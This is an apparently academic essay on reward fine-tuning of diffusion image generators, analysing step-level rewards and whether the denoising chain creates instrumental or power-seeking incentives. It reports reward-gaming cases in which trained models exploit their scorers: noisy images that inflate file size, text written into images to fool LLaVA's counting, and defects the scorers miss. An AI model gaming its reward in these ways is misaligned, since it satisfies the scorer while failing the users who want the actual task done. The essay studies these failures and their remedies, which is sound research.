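Memoryless noise slows training because it is very large at the start of the chain. In *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) go back to a deterministic sampler and penalise the size of the change in the model's velocity. They acknowledge that this does not produce exactly the tilted distribution, but accept the inaccuracy because training converges faster.

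They also extend the penalty, which usually grows with the square of the change at each step, to higher powers p. The ideal change at a step then has size (λ · ‖a‖)^(1/(p−1)), where a measures how sensitive the final reward is to the latent at that point, and λ is the weight on the reward. With p = 2, a step that is eight times as sensitive gets eight times the change. With p = 4, it gets only twice the change. Raising p therefore spreads the changes more evenly along the chain, even though the reward is the same.

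A third modification trains only the last part of the chain, where the largest changes occur in their analysis of simple models. On the four-billion-parameter model FLUX.2-Klein, this cut the time per update from 345 seconds to 32. On a smaller model, SiT-XL/2, training on the last 10 to 15 steps gave the best results.

Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, use adjoint matching to make a model reproduce its training data more faithfully. This depends on reaching the tilted distribution, because if the reward is r(x) = log( p_data(x)/p_base(x) ) and β = 1, multiplying the base distribution by exp(r) gives the data distribution exactly. They estimate this reward with a discriminator that compares real and generated images in the feature space of a pretrained network.

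On SiT, the FID score, which measures the distance between generated and real images in a feature space, fell from 9.38 to 2.62 (lower is better). Scores from human-preference models also rose, although training had not used those models. The discriminator can detect only differences that its pretrained features capture, so even a perfect run would match the data only in those features. The result still suggests that a KL-regularised objective can steer a large model towards a distribution chosen in advance.

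### Rewards for individual steps

A step-level reward is usually meant to speed up learning without changing what the model learns to produce. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of extra reward has this property. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add

F = γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward of every step, where γ is the discount factor. Exactly the same policies are optimal before and after the addition. This is potential-based shaping.

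For a denoising chain, γ is 1, so the additions telescope. Each intermediate latent's potential is added once and subtracted once, which leaves Φ(x_0) − Φ(x_T) over the whole chain. If Φ is zero for every finished image, the total is −Φ(x_T), which depends only on the initial noise. A step that reaches a promising latent gets a bonus, and the later steps cancel it.

A natural potential for reward shaping is the score of the image predicted from an unfinished latent. Adding this shaping to the terminal reward gives each step a shaping reward equal to the rise in the predicted image's score. These shaping rewards add up to the final score minus the score at the start.

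The theorem applies to policies that maximise total reward over the rest of the chain, but a training method may credit each step differently. Suppose the image predicted from the current latent scores 0.5, and the next step can lead to latent A or latent B. From A, the predicted image scores 0.6 and the finished image will score 0.7. From B, the predicted image scores 0.4 but the finished image will score 0.8.

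| Credit for the step | Latent A | Latent B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 0.7 | 0.8 | B |
| All gains from this step onwards | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3 | B |
| Sum of all scores from this step onwards | 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 | A |
| This step's gain alone | 0.1 | −0.1 | A |

Summing the scores rewards high early scores, which B lacks, so it favours A. Crediting each step with only its own gain also favours A, because the later step gets all the credit for B's large later gain. A compromise is to count later gains at a reduced rate λ. The step towards A then earns 0.1 + 0.1λ and the step towards B earns −0.1 + 0.4λ, so the step towards B earns more only if λ is above two thirds.

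### Stepwise-Flow-GRPO

The method in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, finishes each latent quickly with five deterministic steps and scores the result. It then computes the gain g_t, the score after the step minus the score before it. The advantage of a step is

A_t = ( g_t − mean of all gains ) / ( standard deviation of all gains )

with the mean and standard deviation taken over every step of every image in the group. The paper explicitly avoids summing the scores, because that would favour high-scoring predictions over a high-scoring final image. It also points out that the gains telescope, and concludes that maximising them maximises the improvement from start to finish.

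That conclusion holds for the sum of the gains, but the update weights each step only by its own gain, as in the last row of the table, so it would favour A. The normalisation does not change this, because it subtracts one number from both gains and divides both results by another.

The paper's theoretical defence comes from earlier work on submodular rewards, which have diminishing returns. For such rewards, choosing the largest immediate gain is provably close to optimal if the reward also never falls along the way. The paper does not verify either condition for its scorers, and in its own example the reward does fall. The scores of two chains dip, recover and cross before both reach about 0.90.

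The wrong preference comes from the error in the intermediate score. If the score were the exact value of each latent, A would already score 0.7 and B 0.8. The immediate gains of 0.2 and 0.3 would then be the steps' true advantages, and it would be correct to consider only those gains. Finishing the latent in five steps gives a better estimate of its value than predicting the image in one, and the experiments fit this account. Estimates from one to three steps were noisy and made training worse, while going beyond five brought almost no benefit.

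On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the method learned faster than Flow-GRPO with every reward tested and reached a better final score in three of four settings. Training was also faster in wall-clock time, despite the extra scoring. After training on PickScore with classifier-free guidance, the model scored 0.71 on GenEval, compared with 0.68 for Flow-GRPO. Without guidance, both scored 0.60.

The developers also tried giving each step partial credit for later gains (the compromise with λ), but crediting each step only with its own gain worked better. Later gains include randomness from later steps, and this added noise may have hurt training more than correcting the wrong preferences helped.

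### Rewarding similarity to the finished image

*Step-level Reward for Free in RL-based T2I Diffusion Model Fine-tuning* (Liao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoCA, which divides the terminal reward among the denoising steps once the chain is complete, without scoring unfinished images. CoCA computes the cosine similarity between each latent and the final one, then averages these similarities over windows of five steps. A step's share w_t is the rise in similarity in its window divided by the total rise, and its reward is w_t · r(x_0, c).

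Liao and colleagues argue that this is potential-based shaping and therefore keeps the same optimal policies. Their potential is the final reward multiplied by the shares handed out so far. The proof fails because Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem requires a potential that depends on the current state alone, and this one also depends on the finished image. Two chains could pass through the same latent and end in different images, which would give that latent two different potentials.

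Part of the claim still holds, for a simpler reason. The shares always add up to the same number, so a chain's total reward is a fixed multiple of its terminal reward. If every step received credit for that total, the best policies would be the same. But CoCA's normalisation formula turns each step's own reward into that step's advantage, so the size of each share matters.

In the test with A and B, CoCA's result depends on similarity as well as on the final scores. CoCA converts each final score to its distance from the average for that prompt, in standard deviations, and multiplies it by the step's share. If A's image is 1.0 above average with a share of 0.3 for this step, and B's is 1.2 above average with a share of 0.2, the step towards A gets 0.30 and the step towards B gets 0.24, although B leads to the better image. As long as the shares are positive, a step towards an image above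 the average still gets a higher value than a step towards one below it.

One of the paper's ablations suggests that training can lower the aesthetic score when the similarity term dominates. Without the first conversion, training on the aesthetic reward ended at a score of 4.11, below the base model's 5.57. With it, the score was 7.58. This is likely because the raw aesthetic scores are all positive and fairly close together, so the product w_t · r varies mainly with the share. Training would then mostly reinforce steps for bringing the latent closer to the final image, regardless of that image's quality.

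With both stages of normalisation, CoCA outperformed the alternatives on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Liao and colleagues report that the next best method needed 1.25 to 2 times as many scored images as CoCA. The scores below are for prompts outside the training set. TDPO trains a critic to judge individual steps, and "equal shares" divides the terminal reward evenly.

| Method | Aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 |
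|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.63 | 0.53 | 21.67 | 27.69 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 1.01 | 21.81 | 28.44 |
| Equal shares | 6.77 | 0.89 | 21.85 | 28.37 |
| TDPO | 7.27 | 0.94 | 21.96 | 28.61 |
| CoCA | 7.41 | 1.32 | 22.27 | 29.15 |

Dividing the reward equally did no better than DDPO overall, so CoCA's gain seems to come from how it divides the reward. When Liao and colleagues replaced similarity with the scores of predicted images, the aesthetic score on training prompts fell from 7.58 to 6.68, below DDPO's 7.11. They attribute the drop to the scorer being unreliable on unfinished images. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO succeeded with intermediate scores, but it took five steps to finish each latent before scoring it.

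Other stepwise methods keep the final score and change only how much it affects training at each step. According to *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, TempFlow-GRPO multiplies the final image's advantage by a fixed weight for each noise level, and Granular-GRPO trains only the first half of the steps. Between A and B at the same step, both methods would favor B. The latent critic of Liang and colleagues predicts the final score from the latent, so it would also favor B if its estimates are accurate.

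### What the added terms depend on

The path penalty and the step-level rewards can make a latent valuable apart from the image it leads to. The next steps from it may stay closer to the base model, its predicted image may already score well, or it may resemble the finished image early in denoising. In the examples with A and B, such an advantage outweighed a better final score.

These terms add pressures beyond the terminal reward, but they depend only on the prompt, the latents, the finished image, the base model's frozen predictions and the scorer's output. Within an episode, the model controls only the denoising chain. None of the terms rewards it for changing the scorer, a later episode or the training process.

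## Does the chain give the model instrumental incentives?

Reaching a promising latent earns no reward in itself, but training still favours the steps that lead to it. The can-collecting robot's visits to its charger are similar. To judge how similar, we need a definition of an instrumental incentive that fits both cases.

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different goals might all pursue some of the same things, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources, because these help with many objectives. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, associate the thesis with Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who argued that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power for this reason.

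Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's 2012 version combines the claim that certain things would help agents reach their goals with the claim that agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it. Similarly, we can ask whether some latents in a denoising chain are more useful than others for reaching a high score, and separately whether the trained network pursues anything.

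None of the papers on incentives cited here discusses image generators. Their examples include recommender systems, video games and chatbots. The diagrams and calculations below apply these papers' definitions to the denoising chain, but do not appear in the papers themselves.

### Influence diagrams and control incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to study incentives. Such a diagram has one node for the decision, one for the reward (which the paper calls utility), and others for everything else that matters. An arrow from one node to another means the first may directly affect the second. An arrow into the decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

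Their main example is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, and indirectly by influencing the user's opinions. The designers want the system to match posts to the user's interests, but not to make the user's opinions more extreme in order to make their clicks more predictable.

To define the incentive, take an optimal policy and some variable X, such as the user's opinions. Let U be the reward. Now imagine that the system shows its usual post, but X takes the value that it would have had after a different decision d. Call the reward in this imagined case U_(X_d). There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

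E[ U_(X_d) | what the agent observes ] ≠ E[ U | what the agent observes ]

For the recommender, this means keeping the post the same but giving the user the opinions that a different post would have produced. If the expected number of clicks changes, the system gets clicks partly by influencing the user's opinions.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and on to the reward. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the reward, so there is no incentive. For any diagram with such a path, they show that one can choose the numerical relationships so that the incentive exists. "Admits" therefore means that the arrows allow an incentive, but whether a particular system has one depends on those relationships.

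The definition leaves out side effects. Suppose a reward for large image files leads a generator to fill a disk. Every optimal policy might do this, but if free disk space has no effect on the reward, there is no incentive to control it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) uses the same rule to protect what it calls delicate state. In its diagrams, removing a variable's influence on the reward removes the incentive to control that variable.

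Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, so that it gains no reward by changing the user's opinions. This works only if the predictions do not already include the effects of earlier posts on the user.

### Drawing the denoising chain

In the one-step formulation, the diagram has three nodes: the prompt, the finished image (the decision), and the reward. The prompt has an arrow to the image, and both have arrows to the reward. Nothing lies between the image and the reward, so the diagram has no intermediate variable that the model could have an incentive to control.

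For the multi-step formulation, we treat one step as the decision and hold the rule for every other step constant. To separate the network's choice from the sampler's random noise, we define the decision as the mean that the network predicts and the next latent as that mean plus noise. In the diagram, arrows run from the decision to x_(t-1), from there to x_(t-2), and so on to x_0 and the reward. The prompt has an arrow to every step. Every latent after the decision lies on a path from the decision to the reward, so the diagram admits an incentive to control each of them.

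The same check covers everything else in an ordinary fine-tuning run with a frozen scorer:

| Variable | Can the step affect it? | Can it affect this episode's reward? | Can there be a control incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later latents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The finished image | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The prompt | No | Yes | No |
| Noise in later steps | No | Yes | No |
| The scorer's weights | No | Yes | No |
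| Later episodes | Yes, through the weight update | No | No |
| Disk space | Yes | No | No |

The row for later episodes may look odd, because a step does influence them. Its image contributes to an update, which changes the network that makes later images. But DDPO weights a step only by the score of its own image, which this influence doesn't affect.

Everitt and colleagues mention Stuart Russell's concern that an advanced AI system might manipulate its own objective function to obtain reward. In their terms, this would be an instrumental control incentive on the objective function. Such an incentive requires an arrow from the decision to the scorer. This diagram has no such arrow, because the scorer only receives an image and returns a number.

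### Several decisions in a row

*Agent Incentives* proves its criterion only for a single decision and for variables with finitely many values. The restriction to finite values is a small obstacle, since a computer stores a latent with limited precision. The restriction to a single decision matters more, because a chain of 50 steps has 50 decisions. Everitt and colleagues note that earlier work handles such cases by assuming a policy for the later decisions and treating them as part of the environment. The incentive at an early step can then depend on the assumed policy.

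The two-step chain shows this. As before, x_1 = x_2 + a + e_1, x_0 = x_1 + b + e_0, and the reward is −(x_0 − 2)². If b is always 1, the value of a latent is

V(x_1) = −( (x_1 − 1)² + 1 )

so V(1) = −1 and V(0) = −2. The latent 1 is worth more than the latent 0 because the second step will add 1 to either of them, and only the first then arrives at 2 on average.

Now let b depend on x_1, and let the second step add exactly what is missing, b = 2 − x_1. Then x_0 = 2 + e_0 for any x_1, so every latent has value −1. The remaining loss is the variance of the final noise, which no choice of latent can reduce.

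Everitt and colleagues' definition gives the matching result. Let x_2 = 0 and let the first step choose a. With b = 1, the best shift is a = 1, which gives an expected reward of −2. If x_1 instead took the value it would have had with a = 0, the expected reward would be −3. These differ, so there is an incentive to control x_1. With b = 2 − x_1, both expected rewards are −1, so there is no such incentive, although the diagram still has a path from the first step through x_1 to the reward.

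Most cases lie somewhere in between:

| What the second step does | Value of x_1 = 1 | Value of x_1 = 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds nothing | −2 | −5 | 3 |
| Always adds 1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Covers half the remaining distance to 2 | −1.25 | −2 | 0.75 |
| Moves freely, but pays a path penalty (β = 4) | −1.67 | −3.67 | 2 |
| Moves freely | −1 | −1 | 0 |

(In the fourth row, the values include the second step's penalty.) One latent has a higher value than another only to the extent that later steps cannot, or do not, compensate for the difference between them.

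In principle, the last step of a real chain could also ignore its input and output the best possible image for the prompt. All the latents before it would then have the same value. Several things prevent this. One network of limited capacity performs every step, and it was pretrained to make only small changes near the end. The fixed noise at late steps is small, so sampling produces only latents close to the predicted mean, and the policy gradient contains no information about drastic changes. If the objective includes a path penalty, it also penalises drastic changes. These limits explain why a latent with a recognisable fox is worth reaching.

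*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gives the first complete graphical test for which observations can be useful when there are several decisions. It covers "soluble" diagrams, in which the information available at each later decision includes everything relevant from the past. The denoising chain is soluble because it is Markov. The paper suggests extending its tools to instrumental control incentives but leaves that to future work.

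*Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) describes an obstacle to such proofs that closely resembles the last row of the table. In its example, the right choice at the later decision obtains the maximum expected reward whatever was chosen at the earlier one, so the earlier decision makes no difference even though an arrow leads from it.

Treating the choice of the whole policy as a single decision also avoids the problem, and Everitt and colleagues say their framework can handle this. For an image generator, that decision is the choice of the weights θ, which affect every step. The results for the two-step chain stay the same. If the steps can only add constants, every optimal pair has a + b = 2, and giving x_1 the value it would have under a different a lowers the expected reward. If the second step can move freely, this change to x_1 does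 not affect the expected reward.

### Power and reachable outcomes

A control incentive concerns one particular reward. Instrumental convergence makes a broader claim, that some states are useful for many different rewards. Turner and colleagues turn this into mathematics by defining power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V*_R(s, γ) be the highest value obtainable from state s when the reward function is R and γ is the discount factor. Then

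POWER(s, γ) = ( (1 − γ) / γ ) · E_R[ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ]

with the average taken over some distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can either stay put or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

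The theorems compare actions by the outcomes that remain reachable after them. Permuting a reward function assigns the same rewards to different states. If the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another, then, under certain conditions, the first action is optimal for at least as many of these permutations as the second. Turner and colleagues apply a version of this result to Pac-Man. Dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible outcomes, so staying alive is optimal for most reward functions when the goal is to maximise long-run average reward. Because many tasks represent shutdown as a terminal state, Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

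A small chain shows what the theory implies for latents. Suppose there are five finished pictures, numbered 0 to 4, and the last step can move a latent by at most 1. The last step can reach pictures 1, 2 and 3 from latent 2, but only 0 and 1 from latent 0. If we treat a finished picture as a state that repeats forever, and give the pictures independent random scores between 0 and 1, latent 2 has a power of 3/4 and latent 0 has a power of 2/3.

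Suppose the first step chooses between these two latents. Among all the ways to assign five different scores to the pictures, latent 2 leads to a better picture in half and latent 0 in a quarter. In the remaining quarter, picture 1 is the best reachable picture and the latents tie. Keeping more options open is therefore optimal for most scorers, as the theorem predicts.

But a fine-tuning run has one scorer, and the model receives the prompt before the first step. If picture 0 has the highest score for this prompt, the optimal policy goes to latent 0 and gives up the extra options. The power of latent 2 comes from averaging over scores that this run does not use.

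Thorstad makes the same objection to the power theorems in general. An agent maximises its own values, not permutations of them, so what most permutations favour is weak evidence of how a particular agent will behave. Turner and colleagues partly accept this. They note that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, because designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. ImageReward wasn't made by shuffling scores among images at random, so the count over permutations is a poor guide to which latents it favours.

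The number of options also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. The same problem arises with images. A latent that can lead to a million visually indistinguishable images of a fox has more outcomes than one that can lead to a fox, a dog or a cat, but hardly anyone would say that it leaves more options open.

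Strict reachability does not distinguish between latents either. Gaussian noise can in principle carry any latent to any other in a single step, though usually with negligible probability. Every latent can therefore lead to every image, and latents differ only in how likely they make each image. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the general claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but thinks it may predict little, partly because one cannot always rank an agent's options by power.

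### Hedging against the sampler's noise

A denoising policy can still have an incentive to keep options open. The scorer and the prompt stay the same throughout an episode, but the sampler adds noise that the network cannot predict. The policy may therefore increase its expected reward by choosing latents that later steps can still correct.

Suppose pictures 1 and 3 both score 1, and all other pictures score 0. Latents can now be any whole number. After the first step chooses a latent, noise changes it by −2, 0 or +2 with equal probability, and the last step can again move it by at most 1. If the first step aims at 1, the latent lands on −1, 1 or 3, and the last step can reach a good picture in two of the three cases. If it aims at 2, the latent lands on 0, 2 or 4, and the last step can always reach a good picture. The best latent to aim for is therefore 2, which scores 0 as a picture but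 keeps both good pictures within reach.

This is a real form of option-keeping, and the terminal reward alone is enough to encourage it. Something similar already happens in pretraining. A network that minimises squared error learns to predict the average of all the clean images a latent could have come from, and early in the chain there are many, so the prediction is a blend. To tell whether reward fine-tuning taught the model to hedge, one would have to compare it with the base model at the same latents, because a blurred early prediction could come from pretraining alone.

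The options in this example are all images. The theorems about shutdown apply only to agents whose actions affect whether they continue to operate, as Pac-Man's do. In a denoising chain, the sampler fixes the number of steps in advance, so no latent can delay the end. If we treat finished images as terminal states, the corollary that Turner and colleagues use for shutdown reduces to the harmless statement that, for most scorers, any particular image is not the best.

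The policy also has no resources to accumulate. Each step uses the same network and the same amount of computation, and the latent stays the same size throughout. Because one step passes only the latent to the next, the policy could keep something for later only by storing it there. Whatever it stored could affect the reward only by affecting the image, unless the objective also contains step-level terms. A sampler that let the network decide when to stop, or how much computation to use, would need a different analysis, because that decision could then affect the reward through the length of the episode.

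### Does the answer depend on where one draws the diagram?

The one-step and multi-step diagrams can describe the same network with the same weights, producing the same images, but only the multi-step diagram admits incentives to control latents. A critic could reasonably object that an incentive that depends on which diagram we choose reflects the diagram, and that we learn little about the network from it.

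With only a terminal reward, neither diagram contains a way to gain reward apart from the finished image. Every path from a latent to the reward passes through that image, so changing the latents while holding the image constant has no effect on the score. What the multi-step diagram adds is detail about how the model gets a good image. A path penalty adds arrows that bypass the image, running from the latents to a second part of the objective.

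Missing arrows are a more serious problem. The criterion can rule out an incentive to control the scorer only if the diagram correctly shows that no step affects the scorer. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing the causal relationships, and that diagrams have trouble representing relationships that change over time. If people rate the generated images and their ratings train the next scorer, then the images affect that scorer, but a diagram of one episode omits this effect.

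However, researchers can often check for this kind of error. Everitt and colleagues point out that the causal relationships frequently follow from how designers build the agent and its objective. A researcher can inspect a DDPO training program to see whether the scorer's weights stay frozen, what the scorer receives as input, and which scores contribute to each step's update. This is much easier than predicting how a household robot might affect its owner, but the inspection has to cover the actual training set-up, including any human raters, and not just the equations in the paper.

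The diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is. In the two-step chain, the difference in value between two latents ranges from 0 to 3, while the arrows stay the same. Measuring how much a real latent matters requires denoising it to completion many times and averaging the scores, as the branching methods do.

### Does an incentive become a goal?

A correct diagram describes the objective, but training may not produce a network that pursues it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reviews the results on power-seeking and says they have been proved or measured for optimal policies under symmetric reward distributions, for learned goals under certain assumptions about training, and for small grid-based environments. It also warns against applying conclusions about optimal policies to trained ones.

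The warning comes from Alex Turner, who led the work on the power theorems. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward mainly determines which behaviour becomes more likely. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations the robot was running at the time, such as those for recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later learns about the button, it need not try to press it, because training hasn't strengthened any computations about the button.

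Turner says his argument applies to policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which DDPO and DPOK draw on. He also argues that selecting for reward doesn't have to produce reward-seekers, because it selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. For example, if the only goal in the training environment is also the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as it selects for reward. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that aim for it.

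Several researchers disagreed in the comments. Paul Christiano argued that in a system that understands the world well, a rule like "choose what I expect to bring reward" tends to outperform "try to complete the task", so gradient descent would favour it over time. Lukas Finnveden found Turner's view less plausible when the reward always differs slightly from any other sensible target. For instance, a model trained on human feedback could almost always do a little better by working out what the human will reward. Steve Byrnes replied to Christiano that a system may come to value the task from its first few examples and then avoid the situations that would have taught it otherwise.

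The two-step example is nearly enough to show Turner's point for the denoising chain. After training, the model consists of two numbers, a = 1 and b = 1. The objective contains an instrumental control incentive on x_1, by Everitt and colleagues' definition, but nothing in the model represents the target, the reward or the value of x_1. If we changed the target from 2 to 5 after training, the model would still produce numbers around 2.

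A real image generator contains far more than two numbers, so Christiano's argument is harder to dismiss there. In adjoint matching, a network close to the optimum encodes some information about the value of latents, because the ideal shift at each step depends on that value. Liang and colleagues' critic also learned to predict this value, but it was trained to do so.

But a network can learn which latents tend to become good images without representing a scorer. The denoising network receives only a latent, a prompt and a step number. The score enters only as a multiplier in the update after the episode, and there is no evident reason why pretraining on captioned pictures would have taught the network to model its own training. Christiano's premise that the model has a sophisticated understanding of the world therefore seems weak for such a network. It would be stronger for a generator built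 into a large language model that can reason about how people will judge an image.

### Testing for goals

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a way to test for goals through behaviour, based on a definition of intention. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good, provided the same outcome was guaranteed to follow it. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. The definition also covers outcomes wanted as a means to something else. Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive, again for a single decision.

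We rarely know what a system believes, so they also give a behavioural version, in which we guarantee the outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. They apply it to CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to collect a coin, normally at the right-hand end of each level. When researchers put the coin in front of an agent trained on such levels, the agent ignored it and continued to the end. By this test, the agent did not intend to get the coin, even though that was the purpose of the training. Agents trained with coins in many different places did go for the coin.

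An image generator could end up with the same sort of mismatch. For example, the model that Black and colleagues trained on aesthetic scores may have learned a drawing style that usually scores well without learning to aim for the score. If the aesthetic scorer were replaced with one that prefers photographs, the model would keep drawing the same way until it was trained further, because it has no access to the scorer. The pressure towards a high score therefore comes from the training process and need not persist in the network itself.

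A researcher can also intervene on the latents, for example by replacing a half-finished latent with one that already contains a clear fox. If the network continues from there without adding a second fox, it has adapted its behaviour to the change. The base model would probably do the same, even though it has never been given a reward, because it learned in pretraining to complete whatever the latent suggests. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition may ascribe intention to any system that adapts when its environment changes, and that it best fits systems that behave like rational agents. A more informative test for a diffusion model would make the same replacement in the base and fine-tuned models and look for corrections that only the fine-tuned model makes.

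## Has fine-tuning produced strategies that depend on several steps?

Published fine-tuning runs contain many cases of reward exploitation, which show what training favoured. When the only reward is terminal, every exploit must be visible in the finished image, but the strategy that produces it could still depend on several steps. For example, an early step could make a change that raises the reward only because training has also changed a later step to use it.

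### Exploits in the first experiments

Black and colleagues report two clear exploits. When they rewarded large files for long enough, the model stopped drawing anything recognisable and produced high-frequency noise. JPEG compresses noise poorly, so these files really were large, and the fault lay in using file size as the reward rather than in how the scorer measured it.

The second exploit did involve a scoring error. The prompts asked for a certain number of animals, and the score again depended on LLaVA's description of the image. The diffusion model learned to write something like the requested number into the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One image shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". This is a typographic attack, in which text in an image changes how a vision model interprets it.

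A milder case is harder to classify. During training on images of animals doing activities such as riding a bike, nearly all the images became more cartoon-like, although nobody had asked for that style. Black and colleagues suggest that most pretraining pictures of animals doing such things are illustrations, or that simple cartoons are easier for LLaVA to recognise. Only the second explanation would make the style a way of raising the score.

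They also measured over-optimisation by training on one scorer and testing on another. When they trained on ImageReward, the separate aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park" began to fall within 25,000 scored images. They took their sample images from the last version of each model before it visibly deteriorated.

Neither of the two clear exploits, adding noise and writing words, obviously needs unusual coordination between steps. The last few steps could add a lot of noise on their own. Writing words depends on more steps, because the model has to leave room for the letters before it can sharpen them, so the latents must carry information from one step to the next. Drawing a turtle also requires this, and the base model already draws letters this way.

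### Exploits in newer models

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, with and without a KL penalty. They measured image quality on DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts. The table below includes DeQA, an automatic measure of visual quality.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the task | DeQA | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
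| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| Text accuracy | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| Text accuracy | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 |

The two GenEval models place and count objects equally well, but the one trained without the penalty makes much worse pictures. GenEval does not measure picture quality, so losing it did not lower the reward. Because the task scores are equal, Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty does more than early stopping would. This goes against an earlier suggestion, which Black and colleagues cite, that the two may be equivalent in practice. It also differs from Liang and colleagues' results with their latent critic, where runs with and without a penalty looked much the same at equal reward. Liu and colleagues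 add that the penalty lengthens training and that some prompts still lead to reward exploitation.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of scorer on one generator, Janus-Pro-1B. Training on HPS, a human-preference model, led to vivid, over-saturated images. Training on an object detector led to simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. Under every reward they tried, they also found distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head.

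To find out why the scorers allowed this, they collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, one with such a defect and one without. A good scorer should give the image without the defect a higher score. ImageReward was the most accurate of the existing scorers, at 68% when ties count as half. HPS reached 53%, barely above chance, and the aesthetic predictor reached 42%.

However, reward training may simply have failed to remove defects that the base model already produced. On WISE, a separate benchmark, realism rose from 0.355 for the base model to 0.452 after training on HPS. The evidence that the scorers miss defects is stronger than the evidence that reward training caused the defects.

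To address this, they added a defect scorer, a vision-language model that estimated how likely an image was to be free of defects. They refined its instructions using about 200 example images, and it was 80% accurate on the pairs. Adding it to the HPS reward raised realism on WISE to 0.576, but the benchmark's aesthetic score fell from 0.612 to 0.547.

Other remedies also change how the finished image is scored. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) uses an adversarial reward, training the scorer during fine-tuning to distinguish generated images from reference images. The paper reports win rates of 70% for image quality with PickScore as the reward and 85.3% for aesthetics with text accuracy as the reward. It acknowledges that training on PickScore still tends to lower image quality.

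*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that some reward models still encourage garbled text that nobody requested. To counter this, its method checks each image for such text. For faults that are hard to see in one image, such as a gradual drift in style, it compares the image with one that the frozen base model made for the same prompt.

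### Loss of diversity

Liu and colleagues found that training on PickScore without a penalty made the images for each prompt converge on a single style, so that different initial noise gave nearly the same picture. The quality scores in the table do not measure this similarity, because each image is scored separately.

Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024), in *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, measured the diversity of images from a small face-generating model using the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of image a set contains. After DDPO training on the aesthetic reward, the score fell from 10.34 to 4.55, using CLIP embeddings to compare the images. With a reward for small files, it rose to 13.04. A higher score can mean that the images have drifted from the faces the base model learned, so it isn't necessarily better.

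They blame over-optimisation in the early, noisy steps. Their own method often adds noise to an image up to some intermediate level and trains only the steps from there to the finished image. One version kept the Vendi score at 9.89, but it raised the aesthetic score only from 5.11 to 5.18, compared with 5.55 for DDPO. A second version, which chooses the starting point automatically, is better evidence for the method. It reached 5.41, about two thirds of DDPO's gain, and still had a Vendi score of 9.59.

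A terminal reward does not encourage varied images. If one image scores slightly higher than all the others, a model maximizes its average reward by producing that image every time. Diversity may disappear in the early steps, but the objective favours its loss even in the one-step formulation.

### Testing whether the chain causes an exploit

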